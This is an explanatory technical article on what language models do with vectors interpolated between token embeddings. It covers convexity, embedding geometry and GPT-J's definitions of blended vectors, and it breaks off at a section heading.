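# Interpolating between token embeddings in language models: why the points in between are rarely words

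## Tokens, embeddings and what "non-convex" means here

A token embedding is the list of numbers that a language model uses in place of a word or a piece of a word. Interpolating between two embeddings means averaging them number by number, in equal or unequal proportions. The result is a list of the same length, which a program can give the model as if it had come from a word. People often call embedding space "non-convex", meaning roughly that the points between words are not words. The term covers several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

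### From text to vectors and back

A tokeniser cuts a text into tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words are split into several. Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding table, a matrix with V rows (one per token) and d columns. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, write this look-up, which involves no calculation, as e = E[x], where x is the token's number, E is the table and e is the token's embedding. Training sets the values in the table.

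The tables are large. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 50,400 rows of 4,096 numbers for GPT-J, an open model from 2021; 202,048 rows of 5,120 for Llama 4 Scout; and 248,320 rows of 2,560 for Qwen3.5 4B. These counts include some reserved or padding rows that correspond to no text.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from the preceding positions, does more arithmetic at each position, and adds the results to the vector already there. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state. A token has one embedding but can have many different hidden states, because the hidden state also depends on the preceding text.

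Most current models normalise a vector before each component of a layer reads it. The two usual recipes are

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, explain, LayerNorm first centres the entries on zero and then rescales them, while RMSNorm only rescales. (Models usually multiply the result by a learned scale as well.) According to *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), rescaling puts every vector on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of entries.

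The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either vector. RMSNorm stretches it back to the sphere, so the straight segment between the two vectors becomes an arc. The original length still has an effect, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

After the last layer the model compares the final hidden state h with every row of an output table W. The products z = Wh are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

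p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

A "tied" model uses its embedding table as its output table too, while an "untied" model learns a separate table for each. Luo and colleagues note that each row of a tied table receives training signals from both uses. Its position therefore reflects both what the token does as an input and when it is a likely next word.

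### Who can feed in a vector that is not a token

A chatbot user controls only the text. The tokeniser turns the text into token numbers and the embedding table maps each number to one of its rows, so every input position holds one of V possible vectors. Someone who has the model's weights can skip the table and put any d numbers into a position. The layers perform the same multiplications and additions on a vector whether or not it came from the table.

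Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, call the finite set of rows in the embedding table the "space of valid embeddings" and feed pretrained models vectors from outside it, without changing the weights. *Mapping the semantic void* does the same with GPT-J and calls vectors that belong to no token "nokens". Soft prompts, which are short sequences of input vectors learned by gradient descent (the stepwise adjustment that also trains the model), also require feeding the model arbitrary vectors. During ordinary training, the model receives only rows of the table, so its behavior on the points between them is a by-product.

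### Blends, convex sets and convex hulls

A blend is a weighted average of token embeddings in which no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The blends of two embeddings u and v are the points (1 − λ)u + λv for λ between 0 and 1, which form the straight segment from u to v. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. For example, a filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not. The convex hull of a collection of points is the set of all their blends.

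Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and four tokens, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). Their convex hull is the filled triangle with corners at the first three. The token at (1, 1) lies inside it and is a weighted average of the corners, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The midpoint of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), where there is no token. The nearest token is at (1, 1), about 1.4 away, while each endpoint is about 2.8 away.

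The plane in this example is convex, and so is the space of all lists of d numbers in a real model, since the average of two such lists is another one. The set of four tokens is not convex, as the empty point (2, 2) shows. No finite set with two or more distinct points is convex, wherever the points lie, because the segment between any two of them contains infinitely many points. The phrase "non-convex embedding space" on its own is therefore false if it refers to the whole space and trivially true if it refers to the set of tokens.

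### Three claims under one phrase

People who use the phrase usually have something more substantial in mind, and it is one of these:

- A: no token lies near the midpoint of two tokens.
- B: the model does not treat the midpoint as a mixture of the two.
- C: the vectors that a model treats as one concept do not form a convex set.

Testing A requires only the embedding table. We can compute the midpoints between pairs of tokens and find the token nearest each one. A midpoint is exactly half as far from each endpoint as the endpoints are from each other, so we check whether any third token is closer than that, and by how much.

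Which token is nearest to a blend can depend on whether nearness is measured by distance or by angle. Kadav and colleagues show that subtracting the same vector from every row of an output table leaves the predictions unchanged, provided the logits go straight into the softmax. The subtraction also preserves every distance between a row and a blend of rows, but it changes the angles. The nearest token by angle in an output table therefore depends partly on an offset that the predictions do not determine.

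Testing B requires running the model. The tester puts the midpoint where a word would stand in a sentence, records the probabilities for the next token, and compares them with those each endpoint produces in the same place. The tester also has to decide beforehand what would count as a mixture. One candidate is that the midpoint's predictions equal the average of the endpoints' predictions, but this standard is demanding even at the model's last step. Suppose one final hidden state gives "red" 90%, "yellow" 1% and "green" 9%, and another gives 1%, 90% and 9%. The average of the two predictions has green at 9%. Averaging the hidden states instead averages the logits, and the softmax then yields probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the two originals. Green rises to 32%, with red and yellow at 34% each. Luo and colleagues build their model on this difference, because a mixture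 taken after the softmax can express predictions that a mixture taken before it cannot.

Under a looser standard, the model only has to keep what the endpoints share and change gradually where they differ. Marro and colleagues blended "apples" with "bananas" in Llama 3. The blend matched no known token, which is consistent with A, but the model classed it as a fruit in every proportion, and its answer to whether the blend was red changed smoothly from yes to no. For that pair, A is true but B is false under the looser standard.

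To test C, the tester collects many vectors that pass a fixed criterion, such as producing the right answers to a list of questions, then joins them in pairs and checks points along each segment. A single point that fails the criterion establishes C for that concept and that criterion. Finding no such point makes C less likely but can't rule it out, however many segments are checked.

*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) gives an example for a text rather than a concept. It took, for each of five texts, ten sets of learned input vectors that made a model produce that text, and interpolated between all 225 same-text pairs. The straight lines between these solutions passed through points that did not produce the text, but gently bent curves stayed within the solutions, and the longest was only 1.2 times the length of the straight line it replaced. So the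 solutions form a connected set that is nearly, but not quite, convex. By contrast, the final hidden states for which a given token has the highest logit form a convex set, because linear inequalities define it.

The midpoint between two token embeddings can be far from every token even if every concept's region is convex. This would happen if each token sat at the centre of its own disc of equivalent vectors and the discs lay far apart. An experiment that finds no tokens near the midpoints therefore doesn't show that concepts' regions are non-convex.

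### Convex sets and convex functions

In machine learning, "non-convex" also commonly describes loss functions. A loss function assigns a number to each setting of some adjustable quantities, and lower numbers are better. It is convex if its value at a weighted average of two settings never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those two settings. For example, f(x) = x² is convex, but f(x) = (x² − 1)² is not, because it is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but rises to 1 at the midpoint, x = 0.

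Both functions are defined on the number line, which is convex. Similarly, a search over input vectors can have a non-convex loss even though the space it searches is convex, and we can't infer from such a loss where the tokens lie. The two senses are linked because the settings at which a convex function stays below any chosen level form a convex set. So if a soft prompt halfway between two good ones is worse than both, the loss is not convex. But a non-convex loss can still have a convex set of good solutions.

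### Why people expected meaning in between

The expectation comes from an older kind of word vector. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours and kept the vectors that the networks learned. Their best-known example is

king − man + woman ≈ queen

in the sense that "queen" is the word whose vector lies closest to the result. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) added that Madrid − Spain + France lands closer to Paris than to any other word. If plain arithmetic on word vectors gives sensible words, it seems natural that averages should too.

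The arithmetic supports only a weaker claim. Moving "man" to the other side and halving gives (king + woman)/2 ≈ (man + queen)/2. The four words form a parallelogram whose diagonals cross at a shared midpoint, but the equation doesn't imply that there is a word at that midpoint. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives a statistical version of this equation, in which "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "king" and "woman", and attributes the remaining gap between the result and "queen" to errors in the paraphrase. The result of the calculation is an extrapolation to a fourth corner outside the triangle of the three input words, not a blend of them, because "man" has a weight of −1.

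Mikolov and colleagues also excluded the question's own words from the search for the closest word, and most later studies did the same. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words and found that one of them was the closest word in 98% of cases. Accuracy fell less on the widely used vectors trained on Google News, from 74% to 21%, according to Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. The typical answer became "man is to king as woman is to king". The offset from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the gaps between words, so adding it to "king" often gives a point that is still closest to "king".

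One of Linzen's control conditions effectively tests midpoints. For a question such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", it drops Athens and looks for the word closest in angle to the sum of Greece and Oslo, which points in the same direction as their midpoint. With the question's words excluded, this found the intended answer in roughly 12% to 32% of cases, depending on which of three sets of vectors Linzen used. So, apart from the words in the question, the word nearest to a point between two related words can be a fitting one, at least in those vectors and for questions built around such relations.

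Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the same arithmetic on the hidden states of a language model, Llama-2-7b. For sums such as Athens − Greece + China, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first transformed the hidden states with weights from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. On tasks where the method did worse, such as forming present participles, the wrong answer was again often one of the words in the sum.

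The older vectors are also a doubtful guide because they were trained differently. One of the two networks of Mikolov and colleagues averages the vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in its best version, and predicts the missing word from that average. Training on these averages shapes the vectors so that blends are informative. A standard language model instead receives each token's embedding row separately.

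## What the embedding table alone predicts

A model's embedding table is enough to calculate where blends fall among the tokens, without running the model. The calculation is mostly basic geometry, plus the fact that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

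### Halfway between two tokens

Let a and b be two embeddings of equal length r. The cosine of the angle between them, cos(a, b), is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their midpoint m = (a + b)/2 has the squared length

|m|² = (|a|² + |b|² + 2a·b)/4 = r²(1 + cos(a, b))/2

and its squared distance from each endpoint is

|m − a|² = |a − b|²/4 = r²(1 − cos(a, b))/2

If a and b are perpendicular, both expressions equal r²/2, so the midpoint has length 0.707r and lies 0.707r from each endpoint. An unrelated token c, of the same length and perpendicular to both, is √(0.5 + 1) × r = 1.22r from the midpoint. The three tokens are 1.41r from one another. The midpoint is therefore closer to an unrelated token than either endpoint is, because averaging moves a vector towards the centre of the cloud, which is closer to each token than the tokens are to one another.

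Blending more embeddings brings the result closer to the origin. An equal blend of k perpendicular embeddings of length r has length r/√k. It lies r√(1 − 1/k) from each of its endpoints and r√(1 + 1/k) from an unrelated token. With ten endpoints, these distances are 0.95r and 1.05r, so the blend is only slightly closer to its own endpoints than to unrelated tokens.

### When a third token is the closest

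The test of claim A looks for a third token c that is closer to the midpoint than the endpoints are. If c also has length r, its squared distance from m is

|m − c|² = r²(1 + cos(a, b))/2 + r² − r²(cos(a, c) + cos(b, c))

Requiring this to be smaller than |m − a|² and cancelling terms leaves

cos(a, c) + cos(b, c) > 1 + cos(a, b)

For perpendicular endpoints, the cosines of c with a and b must add up to more than 1, as 0.55 and 0.5 do. Random directions in GPT-J's space would give a sum of about 0.02 in magnitude. The condition is stricter for related endpoints. If cos(a, b) is 0.4, the two cosines must average more than 0.7, and if it is 0.6, more than 0.8. Three words that are all equally similar to one another never meet the condition, because 2s > 1 + s would require their shared cosine s to be above 1. So even in a tight cluster of synonyms, one word must lie between the other two to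 meet it.

The condition extends to embeddings of any length. A third token c is closer to the midpoint of a and b than they are exactly when (a − c)·(b − c) < 0, which means that the triangle with corners a, b and c has an angle of more than 90 degrees at c. Equivalently, c lies inside the ball whose diameter is the segment from a to b. That segment is the triangle's longest side because it is opposite the angle at c, so c is closer to both a and b than they are to each other. Therefore, if b is the nearest token to a, no third token can be the nearest to their midpoint.

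If all tokens were equally far apart, the nearest token to any point between two embeddings would always be one of those two. This is roughly the case in GPT-J. *Mapping the semantic void* measured the distances between ten million random pairs of its embeddings and found that they fell in a narrow range. A third token is more likely to be nearest at some point between two related words, but even there the nearest token is usually one of the endpoints.

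One way to turn a blend back into text is to take the nearest token. The blend (1 − λ)a + λb lies a fraction λ of the way from a to b, so unless a third token is closer, the nearest token is the endpoint with the larger weight. As λ increases, the result switches directly from a's word to b's at the halfway point.

### From " radio" to " laundry"

*Mapping the semantic void II*, a follow-up to the GPT-J study, reports measurements that can check this arithmetic. It measures distances from the mean of all 50,257 token embeddings rather than from the origin. 95% of the tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from that mean, in a thin shell around it. The follow-up joined every pair of ten whole-word tokens with a straight segment and divided each segment into ten equal steps. The table follows the segment from " radio" to " laundry" (the spaces are part of the tokens). The middle column gives the follow-up's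 measurements, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Share of " laundry" in the blend | Distance from the mean embedding | Distance from the nearer endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.028 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.855 | 0.293 |
| 40% | 0.759 | 0.587 |
| 50% | 0.751 | 0.734 |
| 60% | 0.771 | 0.587 |
| 80% | 0.886 | 0.293 |
| 100% | 1.071 | 0 |

The angle between " radio" and " laundry", measured from the mean, can be calculated from three of the study's distances. Four times the square of the midpoint's distance, 0.7509, is 2.255, and the squares of the endpoints' distances, 1.0284 and 1.0708, add up to 2.204. The difference of 0.051 is twice the dot product, and dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives a cosine of 0.023, which is about what two random directions would have. The same cosine reproduces the study's eight other distances on this segment to within rounding. The remaining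 pairs are similar, with distances from the mean that fall to around 0.7 near the midpoint.

The segment leaves the shell about a seventh of the way along and re-enters it at about four-fifths. The space it crosses in between is nearly empty. *Mapping the semantic void* counted about 1,000 tokens less than 0.9 from the mean, some as close as 0.06. Those nearest the mean include "glitch tokens", strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that are so rare in the training text that training probably hardly moved them from their random starting positions.

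Such tokens are strong candidates for the nearest token to a blend. A token exactly at the mean would be closer to the midpoint of two embeddings than the endpoints are whenever the endpoints' cosine, measured from the mean, is negative. For " radio" and " laundry" the cosine is barely positive, and the midpoint is slightly closer to the endpoints (0.734) than to the mean (0.751). Blends of many tokens are much closer to the mean than to their endpoints. For example, an equal blend of ten endpoints that are perpendicular and at distance 1, both measured from the mean, is 0.32 from the mean and 0.95 from each endpoint.

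*Mapping the semantic void* reports that the glitch tokens were discovered in clustering experiments on GPT-J's embeddings, where the same handful of implausible strings were the closest tokens to the centres of many different clusters. The experiments used k-means, which defines a cluster's centre as the average, or equal blend, of its members. The token nearest to a blend of many tokens was therefore often one that had rarely appeared in the model's training data.

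### What rescaling can and cannot repair

A midpoint can differ from a token embedding in both length and direction, and normalisation corrects only the length. Suppose two perpendicular embeddings have length r, and we stretch their midpoint to the same length. It still makes an angle of 45 degrees with each endpoint and 90 degrees with an unrelated token. Its distance from each endpoint grows from 0.707r to 0.765r, and its distance from the unrelated token grows from 1.22r to 1.41r. Spherical interpolation, which follows the arc between two vectors instead of the straight segment, passes through the same halfway direction.

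Normalisation also has little lost length to restore in GPT-J. It uses length measured from the origin, and GPT-J's mean embedding is 1.718 from the origin. Tokens lie about 2 from the origin and about 1.003 from the mean. Since 1.718² + 1.003² is close to 2², each token is roughly the mean plus its own perpendicular displacement. Because all tokens share the mean component, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 0.75 measured from the origin, although it is near 0 measured from the mean.

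The midpoint of " radio" and " laundry" keeps all of the shared part and loses length only in the individual part, so its length is about 1.86, or 93% of a token's. Scaling it up by a few per cent restores the length, but its individual part, which distinguishes one token from another, is still an equal mix of the two tokens' individual parts. LayerNorm's centring step does not generally remove the shared part, because it subtracts the average of a vector's own entries, not the average embedding.

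### Corners of the convex hull

Coinciding exactly with a blend of other tokens is a stricter condition than being near one. In a plane this happens easily, as with the token at (1, 1) in the earlier example, but it cannot happen to a vertex, or corner, of the convex hull. A token p is a vertex exactly when some direction h makes h·p larger than h·x for every other token x. The dot product of h with a blend of the other tokens is a weighted average of their values h·x, which are all smaller than h·p, so no such blend can equal p.

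When the number of points and the dimension are both large, the convex hull of random points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has many vertices, and many pairs of points are joined by an edge of the hull. The midpoint of an edge is a blend of its two endpoints and of no other points in the collection. Vertices are rare in low dimensions. A classical result is that, for a fixed dimension d, the number of vertices grows in proportion to (log n)^((d−1)/2) as the number of points n increases. In the plane, going from a thousand points to a million multiplies the number of vertices by only about 1.4. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* calls the intuition behind this result "wildly inaccurate" when the dimension is large too.

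*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) gives a bound that suits GPT-J's shell, using an approach from earlier work by Bárány and Füredi. Draw n points at random from the layer between a sphere of radius r (less than 1) and a sphere of radius 1. All of them are vertices with a probability above 1 − α, provided that

n < √(α · 2^d · (1 − r^d))

The bound holds because the hull of n points takes up very little of a high-dimensional ball. Any point y in the hull is a weighted average of the n points, so at least one of them, x, has a dot product x·y no smaller than y·y. This places y inside the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to x. The hull therefore fits inside n such balls. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, so at most 1/2^d of its volume. When d is large, another random point is almost certain to fall outside all of them.

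Even with an inner radius of 0.9, 38 dimensions are enough for 50,257 points and a 1% chance of failure, and GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) proves a similar theorem for points drawn from the whole ball, which implies that in high dimensions, with probability close to 1, no point in the sample is a weighted average of the others.

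Token embeddings are not random points, though, so training could have put some of them inside the hull. The only way to find out is to check trained embedding tables.

### Tokens that can never come first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that a token strictly inside the hull of the output table can never be the model's top prediction. For any final hidden state h, some other token has a larger logit (the dot product of its embedding with h) and so a higher probability. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the interior token's probability can never exceed 50%, even where the text makes that token a near certainty. The paper's example is "America" after "the United States of", in a model where "America" lies in the interior.

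Demeter and colleagues tested this on small language models with 50, 100 and 200 output dimensions, using an approximate method to sort words into interior and non-interior ones. For each group, they took the 500 words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text. In the weaker of two model designs, the interior words' highest probabilities averaged 0.004% with 50 dimensions and 0.113% with 200, compared with 44% and 99% for the non-interior words. In the stronger design, the average for interior words rose from 0.4% to 40%, so extra dimensions removed much of the effect. The study's counts of interior words are not informative, because the researchers adjusted the method until it classified at least 1,000 words in each model as interior.

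In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) replaced the approximation with an exact test. For each token, they searched for a hidden state that ranks it first. The search started from the token's own vector and, at each step, reflected it away from whichever token ranked first instead. If 2,500 steps were not enough, they used linear programming, which either finds such a state or proves that none exists. Every token could rank first in all seven language models they checked, including BERT and GPT-2, and the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

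GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output and adds no separate bias to the scores, so the result applies to its input embeddings too. Every GPT-2 token's embedding is a vertex of the convex hull, so none is a weighted average of the others.

The exceptions came from translation models. Grivas and colleagues tested 143 of them and found 13 with tokens that can never rank first, all from one family of 32 models with 512-dimensional vectors. Most of the affected tokens are single characters or encoding artifacts, and only two are word stems. A token can be impossible to rank first only if its output vector is an exact blend of other tokens' vectors. However, the search covered only hidden states with entries between −100 and 100, so a more extreme state might still rank some of these tokens first. Tokens that coincide with blends therefore probably exist, but they are rare and seldom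 seen in training, like the ones near GPT-J's mean.

If a token's embedding is a vertex, no blend of other tokens can match it exactly, but one could still pass very close to it. The distances calculated earlier are a better guide to nearness.

Results about output tables also need not hold for the input tables of untied models, so questions about input blends call for measurements of the input table. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) measured the cosines among the same 20,000 tokens in several models and correlated them between models. The Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters ties its input and output tables, while the one with 8 billion does not. The correlation between these two models was 0.87 for their output tables but 0.01 for their input tables.

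### Close relatives

Random pairs of tokens have almost no other tokens between them. Interpolation might work better between related tokens, such as neighbouring numbers or the names of car makers, depending on how nearby tokens are arranged. If they lie along a smooth, gently curved surface, a straight segment between two neighbours stays near that surface. On a circle of radius R, for example, the middle of a short chord of length L is only about L²/(8R) from the arc. The segment may still miss every token, but it stays close to where tokens of that kind could be. If the surface has sharp points, or its number of dimensions varies from place to place, the segment may not stay near it.

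Lee and colleagues found a good deal of local order. They approximated each embedding by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to one, and compared the weights across models of the same family. Most tokens had very similar weights. Some weights can be negative, like that of "man" in the king and queen example, so these sums are not blends. The comparison measures how far the models agree, not how accurately the neighbours reproduce the token.

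Lee and colleagues then estimated how many dimensions each token's neighbourhood occupies by counting the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among the neighbours. In the medium-sized GPT-2, their examples ranged from 508 for "56", whose nearest neighbours include 57, 58, 54 and 55, to 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little visible in common. They describe these values as low, although random vectors scored 605 to 611 on the same measure. The neighbourhood of "56" therefore has only about a sixth fewer dimensions than random vectors do, and several of the other examples have no fewer.

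Lower dimension went with more coherent meaning in GPT-2 (correlation −0.67) and a Llama 3 model (−0.45), but in a Gemma 2 model the correlation between dimension and coherence was weakly positive.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) used a different measure, local dimension, in *The structure of the token space for large language models*. They counted the tokens within a distance r of a given token as r increased. On an evenly filled n-dimensional surface, the count grows like r to the power n, so the local dimension is the slope of log count against log r. In GPT-2, the median was 498 for ordinary tokens and 16 for tokens containing digits. In Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which have 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the medians for ordinary tokens were about 10 and 6 respectively. They concluded that most of the space is not near a token "in any meaningful way", which is a general form of claim A.

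In both studies, GPT-2's number embeddings stand out as unusually orderly. If the embeddings of 55, 56 and 57 lay along a gentle curve, 56 would meet the condition for being closest to the midpoint of the other two. Neither study measured this, and the pattern does not hold in every model. Llemma and Mistral have only a few dozen tokens with digits, and nearly half of those are isolated from all other tokens.

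Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, plotted the number of tokens within a given distance of Llemma's closing-brace token. The count rises almost vertically at a distance of about 1.2, so many of that token's neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it. Most Llemma tokens have a similar structure, though the distance varies. The space around such a token is therefore empty for a long way out.

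### How smooth are the neighbourhoods?

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) turned the counting method into a statistical test. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of a ball. The null hypothesis is that the tokens around a given token look like a sample from a manifold that does not curve too sharply. If so, the count should follow a straight line on the plot of logarithms, and a significant change of slope is evidence against the hypothesis.

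They also tested a looser version, a "fiber bundle", in which the surface has some thickness. Close to the token, the thickness adds extra dimensions, but further away only the surface's own dimensions are detectable. The slope can therefore fall as the radius grows, but not rise.

| Model | Tokens | Neighbourhoods that failed as a manifold | Share | Median dimension at small / larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
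| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 108 / 5 |

The fiber-bundle version failed even less often, with 19 rejections in GPT-2, one in Llemma, three in Mistral and none in Pythia. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the rejections frequent. The test used a significance level of 0.001. Unless Robinson and colleagues tightened it to allow for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce, for example, 50 failures in GPT-2 and 32 in Llemma, about as many as they found.

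The smallest p-values are better evidence than the counts. After accounting for multiple testing, they range from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, so at least some of the irregular tokens are very unlikely to be flukes. A few such tokens are enough to refute the idea that the whole table is a sample from one gently curved manifold, but not to show that a typical neighbourhood is rough. Passing the test is uninformative, so the test doesn't show that the other 99.9% of tokens are smooth. Robinson and colleagues estimated by eye how sharply the surface can curve before the test stops being valid, so some failures could reflect strong curvature instead of a true break.

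The tokens that failed are mostly word beginnings and fragments. Some that failed the fiber-bundle test have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins". A word with two unrelated uses might well sit where two differently shaped regions meet, but the test cannot show why a particular token is irregular.

Lee and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional manifolds approximate the embeddings, which conflicts with these results less than it appears to. They describe what is typical, while the test is meant to find exceptions. The two measures of dimension also work at different scales, and for Llemma alone the median dimension falls from 4,096 to 11 as the radius grows. Someone blending two related tokens would do better to apply the third-token condition to that pair than to rely on either description of the whole table.

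### From positions to readings

The embedding table is good evidence for claim A, at least for typical pairs of tokens. It can't settle claims B and C, which are about what the layers do with a vector, because two models with the same table could process the same midpoint quite differently.

A model's answers partly reflect the positions of tokens in the table. Robinson, Dey and Kushner gave Llemma each of its 32,016 tokens as a prompt and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response. From these 90 numbers per token, they recovered local dimensions close to the larger-radius ones in the table. The small-radius structure barely appeared, which suggests that the model doesn't use much of the fine detail in its tokens' positions. Every prompt was an actual token, so the experiment doesn't show how Llemma would respond to a vector between tokens. GPT-J did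 produce a definition at every step from " radio" to " laundry", including the steps far inside the shell.

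## Asking models what an in-between vector means

The most direct test of claim B is to ask the model about a blend. *Mapping the semantic void II* asked GPT-J for definitions, including those along the segment from " radio" to " laundry", while Marro and colleagues asked six newer models simple questions about objects. A model could respond as if the blend were one endpoint, then change to the other somewhere along the segment, which this section calls a switch. It could also mix its responses to the two endpoints, or respond in a way that neither endpoint explains, as if the blend were a word with its own meaning. Many questions get the same answer in all three cases, so the choice of question matters a great deal.

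### Forty-five segments in GPT-J

*Mapping the semantic void II* used ten whole-word tokens that GPT-J could define well: " London", " transistor", " broccoli", " Laos", " purple", " radio", " laundry", " DNA", " thief" and " trumpet". It took nine points on the line segment between the embeddings in each of the 45 pairs, which gave 405 blends. GPT-J then completed the phrase "A typical definition of … would be" with each blend inserted in the gap. The temperature was zero, so GPT-J always chose its most probable next token and each blend got exactly one definition.

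| Share of " laundry" in the blend with " radio" | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information |
| 40% | a broadcast medium that is not a cable or satellite service |
| 50% | a broadcast station with an officially allocated frequency (shortened) |
| 60% | a place where people go to buy or sell things |
| 70% | a place where clothes are washed |
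| 80–90% | to wash or cleanse by means of water |
| 100% | to wash or clean clothes |

None of these definitions combines radio and laundry. Only the one at 60%, a place of business, fits neither word, and at 70% it becomes a laundry. Blending also brings out a different sense of " laundry", since the model defines the 70% blend as a place but the token alone as a verb. The same happens when " laundry" is blended with " London", " transistor" and " Laos".

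The study's appendix lists every definition, so we can count where the change happens. In all 45 pairs, the definition at 30% still fits the first word and the one at 70% fits the second. The second word's definition first appears at 40% in 7 pairs, at 50% in 11, at 60% in 15 and at 70% in 12, although a few of these are judgement calls.

Some words' definitions cover more of the segment than others. GPT-J defines a blend of 60% " broccoli" and 40% " thief" as a thief, and one of 60% " broccoli" and 40% " London" as a city. It is therefore not simply rounding each blend to the nearest token, which would always make the definition change at the halfway point.

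### What appears at the borders

In about 17 of the 45 pairs, at least one step between the two words has a definition that fits neither. Fewer than 20 of the 405 definitions are like this. The midpoint of " purple" and " radio" is defined as "a person who is not a member of a particular group", and the midpoint of " London" and " radio" as a place where people drink and socialise. A blend of 60% " purple" and 40% " London" is defined as a city on the Hudson River, which fits New York.

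Another experiment in the same study helps to explain them. It moved each of the ten embeddings towards the mean embedding, with no second word involved. The definitions stayed recognisable until the embeddings were at about 50–60% of their original distance from the mean, then became vague, mostly describing people who are members of groups. The midpoint between two embeddings also includes only half of each one's displacement from the mean, and at that strength either word alone would be close to losing its definition.

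Some border definitions look like strange blends of two words but come from only one of them. The midpoint of " Laos" and " purple" is defined as a person who is very proud of their wealth, but moving " purple" alone a little less than halfway to the mean gives a person who is very proud of their appearance. Similarly, the midpoint of " transistor" and " Laos" is defined as a member of the Chinese Communist Party, and moving " Laos" alone about halfway to the mean gives a person who is not a member of the country's ruling party.

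Reduced strength can't explain everything, though. At 40% of its distance from the mean, " radio" alone gives only a member of a group, but a blend of 40% " radio" and 60% " broccoli" gives a radio station. The second word seems to help, perhaps because it keeps the blend further from the mean, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

A vector needs more than a token's typical distance from the mean to get a specific definition. *Mapping the semantic void* tried random vectors at about that distance, and nearly all the definitions GPT-J gave were about membership of groups, power, states of being or the ability to do something. Most blends, however, get a recognisable definition of one endpoint, even when they are much closer to the mean than tokens are. GPT-J evidently responds to the endpoints' directions in the blend.

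### The few real mixtures

A few segments contain definitions that draw on both words. The clearest is the midpoint of " Laos" and " trumpet", which GPT-J defines as an instrument of the trumpet family used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. None of its definitions on the line from " trumpet" to the mean mention Laos. GPT-J defines the blend of " trumpet" and " purple", at 60% " trumpet", as a large flower with a trumpet-shaped corolla that is usually red or purple. From " broccoli" to " purple", the definition changes from a dark-coloured leafy vegetable at 40% to a purplish-red colour at 50%, and then to a colour associated with a plant's flower.

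Other apparent mixtures are weaker evidence, because the model gives similar definitions without one of the two words. It defines a blend of 80% " broccoli" and 20% " purple" as a member of the cabbage family with purple-red flowers, but it also defines a blend of 80% " broccoli" and 20% " transistor" as a vegetable with "a white or purple flower". It defines the midpoint of " purple" and " laundry" as a colour produced by light interacting with a dye. The dye could reflect the link between laundry and cloth, but " purple" alone, at a point closer to the mean, gets nearly the same definition, with a pigment in place of the dye.

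The blend of 40% " London" and 60% " Laos", which GPT-J defines as "a city of the East, situated on the River Thames", may be a fourth case. Even counting this one, only about one segment in eleven has a convincing mixture. Ten steps could miss narrow zones of mixture, but *Mapping the semantic void II* also zoomed in on several borders and found no gradual change from one concept to the other.

### Greedy decoding makes borders look hard

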